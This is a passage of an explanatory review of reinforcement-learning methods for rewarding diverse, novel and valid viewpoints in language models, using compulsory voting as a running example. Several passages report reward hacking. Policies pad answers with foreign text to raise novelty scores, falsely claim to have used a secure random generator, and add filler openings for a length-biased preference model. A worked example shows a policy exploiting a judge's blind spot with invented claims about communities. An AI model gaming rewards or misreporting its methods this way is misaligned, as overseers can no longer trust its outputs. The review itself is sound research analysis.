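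A language model could choose the scales, as one does in the work of Paglieri and colleagues. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), which tried this for robots, warns that scales that merely seem relevant are easy to find, but ones that both drive exploration and produce useful variety are much harder to find. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) instead have a program learn the scales from how simulated robots behave, keeping the few that best capture the differences in behavior. The same approach could work with embeddings of arguments, but it might miss a distinction that appears in only a few texts, such as religious versus libertarian grounds.

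An archive without a grid, like that of Ishida and colleagues, still depends on a choice about which differences count. The embedding model determines which existing entries a new one is compared with, and the judge's instructions determine what it treats as new. If the embedding model places the religious objection near three arguments from liberty, the judge compares it only with those and may classify it as a variation on the same theme. If the judge accepts minor differences as new, the archive may instead fill with new anecdotes for old arguments.

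Developers can at least state openly what they count as new. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) gave debating models a rule listing five ways to add something new: an argument, an example, a causal mechanism, an effect on some group, or a tradeoff. A search for viewpoints could give full credit for a new argument and none for a new example. With that scoring, the story of one Christadelphian who refused to vote would earn no credit if the archive already contained the religious objection, but full credit if it were the first text to explain why a believer might refuse.

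## Can reinforcement learning reward new answers directly?

Archiving unusual answers does not change the model that wrote them. Developers can add a novelty reward to training to make a model give such answers in ordinary use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* with Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), developed at Meta's research lab FAIR with two universities. Darling compares whole responses to the same prompt, whereas OP-GRPO's uniqueness term compares the views within one response.

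### Darling

For each prompt, training goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. A quality model scores each one.
3. A small classifier decides, for each pair, whether the two responses mean the same thing.
4. A response's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning.
5. GRPO uses the product of the two scores as the reward.

For a group of *n* responses:

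diversity = responses that differ from this one / (*n* − 1)

reward = quality × diversity

In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from only two of the other three jokes, so it keeps 2/3 of its quality score. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so they keep their full scores.

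The classifier was trained on the same human-labelled pairs as NoveltyBench's and was about as accurate. Darling also drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because dividing magnifies tiny differences between noisy quality scores.

For general requests and creative writing, the researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Quality scores came from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The researchers compared Darling with GRPO on quality alone and with two other methods. DivPO teaches a model to prefer the most unusual of its good responses, and GRPO-Unlikeliness raises the reward of responses that the policy finds improbable. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

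| Training | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Training that rewarded only quality cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, while Darling preserved it. Darling also scored highest on quality, so Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding diversity improves quality.

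Further tests in the Darling paper weaken that conclusion for writing. GRPO without the division by standard deviation reached a win rate of 52.6 percent, so dropping that step accounts for more than half of Darling's lead over ordinary GRPO. On a separate set of creative writing prompts, it accounts for nearly all of the lead. Dropping the step does not explain Darling's variety, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. However, NoveltyBench counts distinct answers using its own classifier, which was trained similarly to Darling's, so the test resembles what Darling was rewarded for.

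The evidence from mathematics is cleaner, because dropping the division made almost no difference there. A program checked the answers, and a new classifier judged whether two solutions used different strategies. On four competition benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model solved 23.4 percent of problems at the first attempt after training with GRPO and 26.9 percent after training with Darling. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts (pass@128) was 53.4 percent with GRPO and 61.0 percent with Darling. Darling probably did better because a model that tries several methods finds correct solutions it would otherwise miss, which gives training more to reinforce.

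### Multiplying and adding

Darling multiplies quality by diversity, but many other methods add such scores together. Suppose a policy writes eight short essays against compulsory voting. Six argue from the freedom to abstain, one gives the religious objection, and one argues that ballots waste paper. The quality scores below are the ratings from the earlier grid example on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Essay | Quality | Diversity | Product | Sum |
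|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to abstain (six essays) | 0.8 | 2/7 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| Religious objection | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Argument from paper | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Both rewards favour the religious objection. The product puts the argument from paper last, while the sum puts it slightly above the six sensible essays. If the argument from paper had zero quality, its reward would be 0 under the product and 1.00 under the sum.

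An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes the answer more common if the advantage is positive and rarer if it is negative. With the product, the advantage is 0.43 for the religious objection, −0.04 for each common essay and −0.17 for the argument from paper. With the sum, the argument from paper gets −0.06, so training still makes it slightly rarer. Doubling the weight on diversity would raise that to 0.47, and training would then make the argument more common.

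Li and colleagues found little difference in practice between adding the two scores and multiplying them. Adding them, after putting them on the same scale, gave a win rate of 53.2 percent and 5.23 distinct answers. They chose multiplication largely because it has no weight to tune.

The product also depends on what a quality score of zero means. In mathematics, a wrong answer earns exactly zero. The preference model in Darling's writing experiments is of a common type called Bradley–Terry, which learns only the differences between scores:

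chance that people prefer *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of *a* − score of *b*)))

Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, but the products would become 3.09 for the common essays and 10.1 for the argument from paper, which removes the protection against nonsense. Negative scores are also a problem, because a rare response then loses more than a common one of the same quality. A developer therefore has to set the scale so that worthless answers score close to zero.

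### Rare strategies within a group

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, also compare a response with others in its group, but they apply the correction later. In their uniqueness-aware training, a larger model reads eight solutions to a problem and sorts them by strategy. If *f* solutions share a strategy, each one's advantage becomes

ordinary GRPO advantage × 1/*f*^α

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, five correct solutions that share a method together get the same push as one correct solution with a different method. Inverse probability scaling, by comparison, divides the reward before GRPO calculates the advantage.

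The religious objection does worse under the later correction. Its quality of 0.7 equals the average of the eight essays, so its advantage is zero both before and after the weighting. The argument from paper keeps its full penalty of about −2.6. This method therefore guards well against nonsense, but it helps a rare view only if the quality model already rates it above average. It also doesn't help a rare solution when all eight solutions are correct, because every advantage is then zero.

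The researchers trained models on mathematics, physics and medical cases. They summarised success over 1 to 64 attempts as the area under the pass@k curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, the area was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary GRPO and 0.160 after uniqueness-aware training. In medicine, the area was only slightly higher after uniqueness-aware training (0.564) than after GRPO (0.560).

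They also collected human solutions to 20 competition problems, merged those with the same core idea, and checked how many of the resulting methods a model used in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five human methods, while the starting model used two. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. It also measures coverage only against a fixed list of human methods.

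### Answers from earlier in training

A response can be rare in its group even though the policy has given it thousands of times before. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, therefore count how often the policy has given each final answer to a question during training. If it has given an answer *N* times, they add a bonus to the advantage:

bonus = *c* / √*N*

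In the experiments, *c* was 0.1 or 0.2. Counting is practical because mathematics questions received fewer than 50 different final answers on average, even over many samples.

This simple bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably help on new ones, perhaps because it led them to keep returning to wrong answers. A better version subtracts a constant from 1/√*N*. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the policy has given fewer than four times and negative once the count passes four. At its best point in training, Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt success rose from 40.3 to 41.9 percent on one training set, and its success within 32 attempts rose from 62.7 to 64.2 percent. On the same set, Llama 3.1 8B's first-attempt success rose from 21.8 to 24.3 percent, but its success within 32 attempts fell from 47.4 to 44.8 percent.

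Song and colleagues explain that a model can explore widely during training and still not give varied answers at the end. It could give the same rare answer eight times in one group and collect the historical bonus each time. They therefore also tested a penalty for repeating answers within a group. At the end of training, Llama solved 36.2 percent of problems within 32 attempts with ordinary GRPO, 39.3 percent with the historical bonus and 41.0 percent with the repetition penalty.

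They also found that a loss of variety spreads between questions. As training concentrated on correct answers to solved questions, the policy gave fewer different answers to unsolved ones, which had produced no correct answers to reinforce. A closed-set coverage reward might similarly reduce the variety of a model's answers to questions without a written list, but these experiments covered only mathematics.

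The counts would be much harder to keep for essays than for numbers, and the researchers limit their method to tasks with checkable answers and few possible outcomes. The bonus also rewards novelty regardless of quality. With *c* = 0.1, the first argument from paper would receive 0.1, too little to offset its penalty of 2.6. The religious objection would receive the same 0.1 and no other help.

### Scoring a whole set of attempts

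Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, give one score to a set of attempts:

set score = average reward × share of attempts that are distinct

Every attempt in the set then gets the same update, based on how the set compares with other sets from the same starting point. Training can therefore reinforce an unsuccessful attempt because it made the set more varied. This is useful when a failed route is a step toward a successful one.

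They tested the idea on simulated agents that move through rooms and follow instructions such as picking up an object. Two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. On the pickup task, the agents succeeded 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 and 33.4 percent for two standard algorithms. The lead was smaller on the other four tasks, and on two of them a standard algorithm with a bonus for rarely tried actions did slightly better. In another experiment, a model had to name triangles in a network that it could learn only from examples and feedback. After training with this method, it named 77 valid triangles, 76 of them different. After standard training, it named 84, but only 48 were different.

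Multiplying quality by diversity does not protect against nonsense here, because the product is calculated for the whole set, not for each essay. The researchers count diversity as zero if all the essays in a set make the same argument, so four essays on voting that all argue from the freedom to abstain score zero. If the argument from paper replaces one of them, the average quality is 0.625 and half the essays are distinct, so the set scores 0.31. With the religious objection instead, it scores 0.39. If most sets contain only the common argument, either replacement puts a set above average, so training reinforces the argument from paper along with the rest of its set.

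### Assigned roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment (MODA), which assigns the model a numbered role, from "role 1" to "role 6". The model answers the same prompt in each role, and each answer earns a reward for how far its embedding is from the nearest of the other five. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. Without a role, it gives an ordinary single answer.

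MODA adds quality and diversity, but a response earns the diversity reward only if a preference model scores it above a threshold. The threshold comes from five answers that the starting model gave to the same prompt:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

Once an answer passes the threshold, its diversity reward doesn't depend on its preference-model score, although a separate quality term still does. If the religious objection passes, this could favour it more than Darling's product would. The argument from paper earns no diversity reward if it falls below the threshold.

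The researchers tested MODA on two creative writing tasks and two tasks about scientific ideas. For Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, the average results were:

| Training | Distance between embeddings | Diversity by a separate classifier | Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| Darling, on MODA's training data | 0.312 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
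| MODA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

MODA has a large lead in embedding distance partly because it was trained on that kind of measure and Darling was not. The two are almost equal on the separate classifier's measure. Darling also lost accuracy in this retest, so its gains in quality may depend on the model and the data.

The new variety can be limited, as one published example shows. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

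Removing the threshold had the effect the voting example suggests. A plain sum with a diversity weight of 1 increased variety only modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more, but the model became less accurate when it answered in its roles.

### How models exploit these rewards

A policy can raise its diversity score without offering anything new. Li and colleagues replaced Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to follow its final answer with text in other languages or comments on the problem. One solution ended with notes on which parts had been hard, what the model had learned and how it would rate the problem's difficulty. First-attempt accuracy was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent when training on quality alone.

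A classifier that compares meaning prevents this trick but may count an old answer as new if its justification changes. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in all four published samples. After Darling training, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four responses included a claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, although it had only written text. On the voting question, a model could likewise repeat the argument about the freedom to abstain with a new invented anecdote each time.

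The other methods include defences against such behaviour. Song and colleagues make their bonus act only on the reasoning before the final answer, so that it does not directly change the probability of the answer's text. MODA penalises excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the assigned role. Without the language penalty, quality fell in some runs because the models mixed languages.

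Models can also learn to exploit the quality score. MODA's preference model gave long answers higher scores, and a GLM-4 model trained on it began adding needless openings such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the openings raised the score only to 3.3.

### Quality on contested questions

In the experiments on mathematics and simulated agents, a program could check whether the model succeeded. Questions about compulsory voting have no answer key, so a developer using these methods on them would probably rely on a preference model, as Darling and MODA do for writing.

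A preference model trained on a mixed population mainly records how many people prefer each answer. If 80 percent of raters prefer an essay about personal liberty to one about religious duty, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the gap between their scores at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same whether those raters found the religious essay badly argued or simply did not share its premises.

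Darling's diversity score can offset a moderate bias of this kind. In the group of eight essays, the religious objection has a positive advantage if its quality score is above about 0.21, roughly a quarter of the common essays' score. If the preference model rated it 0.15, training would make it rarer despite its high diversity score.

Raters may also favour answers because they sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They draw on cognitive psychology, report evidence of the bias in preference datasets, and argue that it is a central cause of diversity collapse.

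The earlier formula for the optimum shows how such a bias would work. As a rough model of familiarity, suppose that the reward includes a bonus of γ ln π₀(y), which is higher for responses that the starting model finds probable. If R is the rest of the reward, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + γ/β) × e^(R(y)/β)

Setting γ = β squares the starting ratio between the probabilities of equally good responses, a ratio that would otherwise stay the same. If answers with the religious objection start out 18 times rarer than equally good answers without it, they end up 324 times rarer.

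Most of the loss in Olmo 3 came from imitating sample answers, before any training on preferences, so typicality bias can't directly explain that part. The bias could still have contributed indirectly if the models that wrote those samples had picked it up from their own training.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to avoid the bias without further training. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a program can then pick one answer at random, using the stated probabilities as weights. A model asked for one joke tends to give the same typical joke each time, but a varied list is the natural response to a request for a distribution.

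In creative writing, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and more capable models benefited more. But the method doesn't add a test of validity, so a list of views on voting could include the argument from paper.

Later work supports leaving the random choice to a program. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, in one example, a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs, far from the distribution it was supposed to follow. The study tried prompts that told the model about its bias, gave it 20 examples with the right frequencies, or set out a procedure for drawing a random answer. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews other studies that found a similar gap, including one on rock-paper-scissors.

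*String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and use it to choose an answer. When the MODA researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, the average embedding distance rose from 0.174 to 0.230. But in 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, the method produced about 16 different shades, compared with 18 from ordinary sampling and 40 from MODA.

The probabilities that models state may also be wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which repeatedly asks models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 US airports, cites evidence that language models are poorly calibrated when they give numbers. If a model gives the religious objection a probability of 2 percent, that is not evidence that 2 percent of people hold it. A developer who wants distributional pluralism still needs survey data, while one who wants Overton pluralism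 can show the user the whole list and ignore the probabilities.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also presents Verbalized Sampling as a way to collect responses for reinforcement learning. If Verbalized Sampling made the religious objection more common among those responses, a reward such as Darling's could reinforce the objection in more groups, provided that the quality model scored it highly enough.

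## Which new views are valid, and can a reward recognise them?

A reward for new views needs a test of validity. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, and developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The "or" matters, because the two tests often disagree:

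| View | Does evidence support it? | Would many people agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Religious objection to compulsory voting | Unclear, since no study could show that God forbids voting | No |
| A popular falsehood | No | Yes |
| A sound argument that nobody has yet made | Yes | Unknown until someone asks |
| Argument from paper | No | No |

Read literally, the definition includes the popular falsehood and probably excludes the religious objection. Requiring a view to pass both tests would exclude the falsehood, but it would also exclude the objection more firmly.

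Sorensen and colleagues suggest a way of applying the definition that is more favourable to minority views. Researchers would survey people, group their answers, and then poll the public on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support required. Someone who rejects the theology behind a believer's objection may still think the objection is reasonable, so a view that one person in 500 holds could win a majority. It could also lose badly if the public dislikes the group that holds it.

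*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that Overton pluralism treats plurality as listing views, and asks what counts as reasonable "and for whom". It suggests tying each view to the social role it comes from. If an answer labels the religious objection as a belief of many Christadelphians, a researcher can check that claim by asking them. But the label doesn't settle whether an answer should include the view, since a hate group's beliefs would pass the same check.

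### A public list or a judge's discretion

The case for a fixed list is that anyone can read it before training starts. A Christadelphian who sees the five listed views on compulsory voting can point out that the religious objection is missing. If the list comes from a survey, critics can ask who took part. When the trained model omits a view, they can trace the omission to the list and to the people who wrote it.

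This protection helps only people who know that the list exists. OP-V2 has lists for more than 30,000 situations, and a small religious community is unlikely to review them. An open criterion, which a judge applies to each new view, could admit the religious objection the first time a model produces it. It could also admit arguments that arise after a change in the law or a new study.

Whoever chooses the judge and writes its instructions decides what counts as valid. The judge may be a language model that gives thousands of verdicts during training, and nobody reads most of them. A developer could publish every view the judge accepted or rejected. That would be another list, but people could contest it as it grew. Whether outsiders can see the verdicts and get them changed therefore matters more than whether the list is fixed at the start.

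### When showing both sides misleads

Even a list of valid views can create false balance by misleading readers about how much support each one has. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this with four statements that a panel of leading US economists had already judged:

| Statement | Experts who agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
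|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of 393 online participants saw one statement with its exact percentages. Some also read a short comment from an expert on each side. All rated how far the experts agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen experts would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further experts would agree with the statement.

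The comments made it harder for participants to tell the high-consensus issues from the divided ones (p = 0.001). They lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and surge pricing and had little effect on the other two issues. Participants who read comments on a high-consensus issue were also less inclined to think that experts agreed enough to guide policy. The effect was modest, but it occurred even with the correct percentages on the same screen.

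Sorensen and colleagues suggest countering false balance by stating the support or certainty behind each view. Koehler's result shows that this may not remove the problem entirely, but it can still help. In a study by Imundo and Rapp, described by Northwestern University (2022), emphasising the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny it.

Giving the better-supported side more speakers seems less promising. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly German university students, a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. In all three experiments, the debate made viewers less willing to get vaccinated. The researchers found no evidence that this effect was smaller with five advocates and one opponent than with three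 of each. In two experiments, intentions to get vaccinated and confidence in the vaccine fell less among participants who first read a short explanation of false balance. A model could put a similar warning before its list of views, but these experiments did not test chatbot answers.

The order of views may also matter. Koehler's participants were more willing to let expert opinion guide policy when the comment from the expert who agreed came first (3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87).

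Expert consensus can't settle whether voting *should* be compulsory, but whether compulsion raises turnout is partly a factual question. A judge would therefore have to assess the evidence for factual claims separately from whether a view is defensible. A reward that gives one point for every valid view scores a view supported by 93 percent of experts the same as one supported by 2 percent.

A judge's scale may also be too coarse to detect false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three language models answered users sceptical of science. A model judge that scored false balance from 0 to 3 registered almost no change. A finer measure of wording showed that one model, Llama, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often when the user was sceptical. None of the models retreated into false balance, but they had not been trained with a reward for covering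 many views.

### The arithmetic of a validity judge

Suppose a model produces 100 new views on compulsory voting, of which 10 are valid. A judge that passes 90 percent of valid views and 10 percent of invalid ones would pass 9 valid views and 9 invalid ones, so half of the rewarded views would be invalid.

In general, if *p* is the share of new views that are valid, *t* the share of valid views that pass and *f* the share of invalid views that pass, then

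share of rewarded views that are valid = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same judge, the result depends heavily on *p*:

| New views that are valid | Rewarded views that are valid |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

The judge's verdicts could therefore become less trustworthy as a search goes on. At first, a model may easily find valid views that the list left out. Once those are in the archive, most of what counts as new may be nonsense. If only 10 percent of new views were valid, the judge would have to reject at least about 99 percent of the invalid ones for 90 percent of rewarded views to be valid.

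Requiring a second judge to agree helps less when the two judges make some of the same mistakes. If the second judge's errors were independent of the first's, about 8 valid views and 1 invalid view would pass both, and 90 percent of the rewarded views would be valid. If the second judge repeated half of the first's mistakes, 4 or 5 invalid views would pass, and about 64 percent of the rewarded views would be valid. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among language models are not a general way to make judgements more reliable, because the models' errors are not independent. It tested judgements of how well responses followed instructions, not of whether opinions were valid.

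The examples in a judge's prompt can raise *f*. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged answers to questions about videos after seeing sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, it accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than human raters did, and most of its errors were wrong acceptances. An equal skew toward rejection did not make it too strict. Showing a validity judge mainly examples of overlooked minority views might cause a similar bias. If *f* rose from 10 to 30 percent in the voting example, only a quarter of the rewarded views would be valid.

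### What training does to the judge's errors

A judge that rewards as many invalid views as valid ones can still teach a policy to produce valid ones. On average, a valid view earns 0.9 and an invalid one 0.1. GRPO compares responses with their group's average, so learning depends on the difference, *t* − *f*, known as Youden's index, which is 0.8 here. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, under its model of training, wrong answers disappear if the index is above zero and come to dominate if it is below zero. If the index is positive, the judge's errors mainly slow training down.

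This reassuring result depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose every response contains one new view and otherwise earns the same reward. If each invalid view has the same 10 percent chance of passing, the earlier formula for the optimum, with β = 0.1, gives valid views a 99.7 percent share.

Now suppose that the judge has a blind spot. It always passes an invented claim that some named community holds a view, and never passes any other invalid view. If 9 of the 90 invalid views are of this kind, the judge still passes 10 percent of invalid views before training. But an invented claim now earns 1 and a valid view only 0.9:

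| Kind of new view | Before training | Optimum if errors are spread evenly | Optimum if the judge has a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 10% | 99.7% | 29% |
| Invented claim about a community | 9% | under 0.1% | 71% |
| Other invalid view | 81% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

A test of the judge before training would give the same error rates in both cases. With the blind spot, training raises the share of valid views from 10 to 29 percent, but also the share of rewarded views that are invalid, from 50 to about 73 percent. With β = 0.05, invented claims would make up 87 percent of the policy's new views. A developer would therefore need to retest the judge on the policy's views as the policy changes, because the original test can't show which errors the policy will learn to exploit.

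Programming experiments support the optimistic case when errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately corrupted the verdicts on a model's programs. The model's best average score on the real tests was 0.892 when 5 percent of both good and bad programs got the wrong verdict, and 0.899 when 15 percent did. It was 0.781 when 50 percent of each did, a level at which the verdicts carry no information. These figures mostly come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

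*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring flaws in programming tests. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow in any of its three model families. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the flawed tests went to programs with real bugs, and this was concentrated in particular tasks. An average over all questions could similarly hide a judge's failures on questions about religion.

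A program either works or doesn't, which limits how far a policy can exploit a test, but an essay can seem valid in many more ways. The model described earlier, which learned to claim it had used a secure random number generator, shows how easily a policy can learn to supply false support for an answer.

### Judges of minority and unfamiliar views

An average pass rate of 90 percent for valid views can also hide a much lower rate for unfamiliar ones. If 80 of 100 valid views are familiar and 98 percent of them pass, the average is still 90 percent when only 58 percent of the other 20 pass. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to check automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

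*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whether preference models, which it calls reward models, favour some groups' opinions. The study gave seven open models 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. It turned each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with how people in 60 demographic groups had answered.

How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People with incomes below $30,000 ranked fairly high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Even a large panel of such models could therefore share a bias against a group. Elle also found no evidence that prompt instructions could steer the models away from their biases.

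Most of these models date from 2023, and matching a group's opinions is a different task from recognising that they are defensible. A newer language model asked explicitly whether a view is valid may do better. None of the judge studies above tested this directly, which would mean mixing real minority views from interviews with plausible invented ones and comparing the judge's errors across communities.

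### Penalties and bonuses

The simplest use of a validity judge is to penalise views that fail. Another is to pay a bonus for new views that pass. With the 90-and-10 judge and amounts of 0.1, adding one new view changes a response's expected reward as follows:

| Rule | Valid view | Invalid view |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failing | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Bonus for passing | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Both | +0.08 | −0.08 |

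A penalty alone discourages every new view, including the religious objection, because even a valid view sometimes fails and gains nothing when it passes. A bonus alone rewards invalid views, since a policy could add ten of them and expect to gain 0.1, slightly more than for one valid view. Using both gives the right incentives on average, but an invented claim that always passes because of the blind spot would still earn the full 0.1.

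For contested questions, both rules are still proposals. Sorensen and colleagues suggest listing unreasonable answers and detecting them with an entailment model. This could be used to penalise such answers, but they did not train a model this way. The nearest tests of a bonus are methods that combine novelty with quality, which researchers tried mainly on creative writing and mathematics.

### Counting errors instead of matching answers

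A penalty doesn't need a list of unreasonable views if a judge can find the faults in a response. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, built a reward on this idea. They argue that counting errors suits tasks that meet three conditions:

- Many different outputs are acceptable.
- An output is good if it has no errors.
- A judge can identify and locate the errors.

Their task was virtual try-on, where a model edits a photograph so that a person appears to wear a different garment. The fabric can fall in many acceptable ways, but a wrong sleeve length or a changed face is an error. A judge scored each image from 0 to 1 on five aspects, such as realism and how well the edit preserved the garment's colour and pattern. The average of the five scores was the reward for GRPO.

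Asking the judge to list the errors and computing the score from that list worked poorly. The judge might find no errors in one image and 17 in a nearly identical one. The researchers got steadier training by telling the judge to count errors internally and output only the scores and a short summary. They also rescaled the scores within each group.

A separate measure found fewer weighted errors per image after this training than after training on a rubric, a checklist of what a good image should have. There were 5.31 errors rather than 5.60 when the garment was photographed flat, and 5.20 rather than 5.53 when another person was wearing it. Training on a simple overall score came closer, with 5.37 and 5.28. A human study of 25 cases supported using the measure to choose the best image, but it didn't test whether people preferred the trained model's images.

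Answers about compulsory voting meet the first condition but only part of the other two. A judge could look for false facts, conclusions that don't follow, duplicated views and beliefs attributed to people who don't hold them. It would catch the argument from paper without needing a list of valid arguments. But an answer that gives only the case from civic duty may contain no errors, so the error count would have to be combined with a reward for coverage. A judge that counted omissions as errors would need some idea of what belongs in the answer, which would amount to another list. Dropping the itemised errors made training steadier for images, but here it would leave people who hold a view with less to contest if the judge marked that view down.

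Rewards based on reference answers can still beat judges that don't use them. Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained models to follow open-ended instructions in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026). Their reward checks a response for keywords from up to three reference answers and for stylistic features such as length. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks, compared with 28.3 when trained with a rubric-based judge and 28.8 with a preference-based reward model. Using several references worked better than using one.

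These references were examples of good answers to ordinary requests, and the benchmarks did not test coverage of opinions. A keyword reward would also not reward the religious objection if no reference mentioned it. Still, the result suggests keeping a good list for the views it contains and using a judge only for views that are not on it.

### A list that the public can extend

People could add missing views themselves through a tool like Polis, whose grouping method OvertonBench adapted. Polis participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, so the list of statements grows during the discussion. A developer could run a consultation like this for each question and add to the reference set the statements that meet some rule.

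Whom this helps depends on the rule for admitting statements. Suppose 1,000 people take part and only 20, all believers, agree with the religious objection. A rule that requires agreement from 5 percent of participants would exclude it. A rule that admits any statement with ten supporters would include it, but would also let ten pranksters add the argument from paper. Asking participants whether a statement is reasonable, as well as whether they agree with it, would help to distinguish the religious objection from the argument from paper, though a hostile majority could still vote down a minority's belief.

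OvertonBench used voting only to measure coverage, not to train a model on a growing list of views. A developer who trained on such a list would face another difficulty, because adding the religious objection has no effect if the policy no longer produces that objection. The developer might first have to put it into some sample answers for the policy to imitate.

The believers also have to take part, and organisers might have to interview those who avoid politics altogether.

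### Asking for the views that models leave out

Another approach is to change the choices people see when they give feedback. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers only secular replies, nobody can express a preference for a religious one, however many believers take part.

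To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four responses to each. Three were written and selected to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression.

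People's preferences spread over the whole range in every country. The 21 language models tested on the same requests gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive answers in English. Only 41 percent of people's average scores fell within the region that contained the models' average scores. Making the sampling more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

The researchers then changed how they generated the choices. Normally, developers sample each response separately. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values", all at once. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows how often a set of four contained at least one response with the given values, averaged over models:

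| Values | Four separate samples | Four responses requested together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Security | 30% | 53% |

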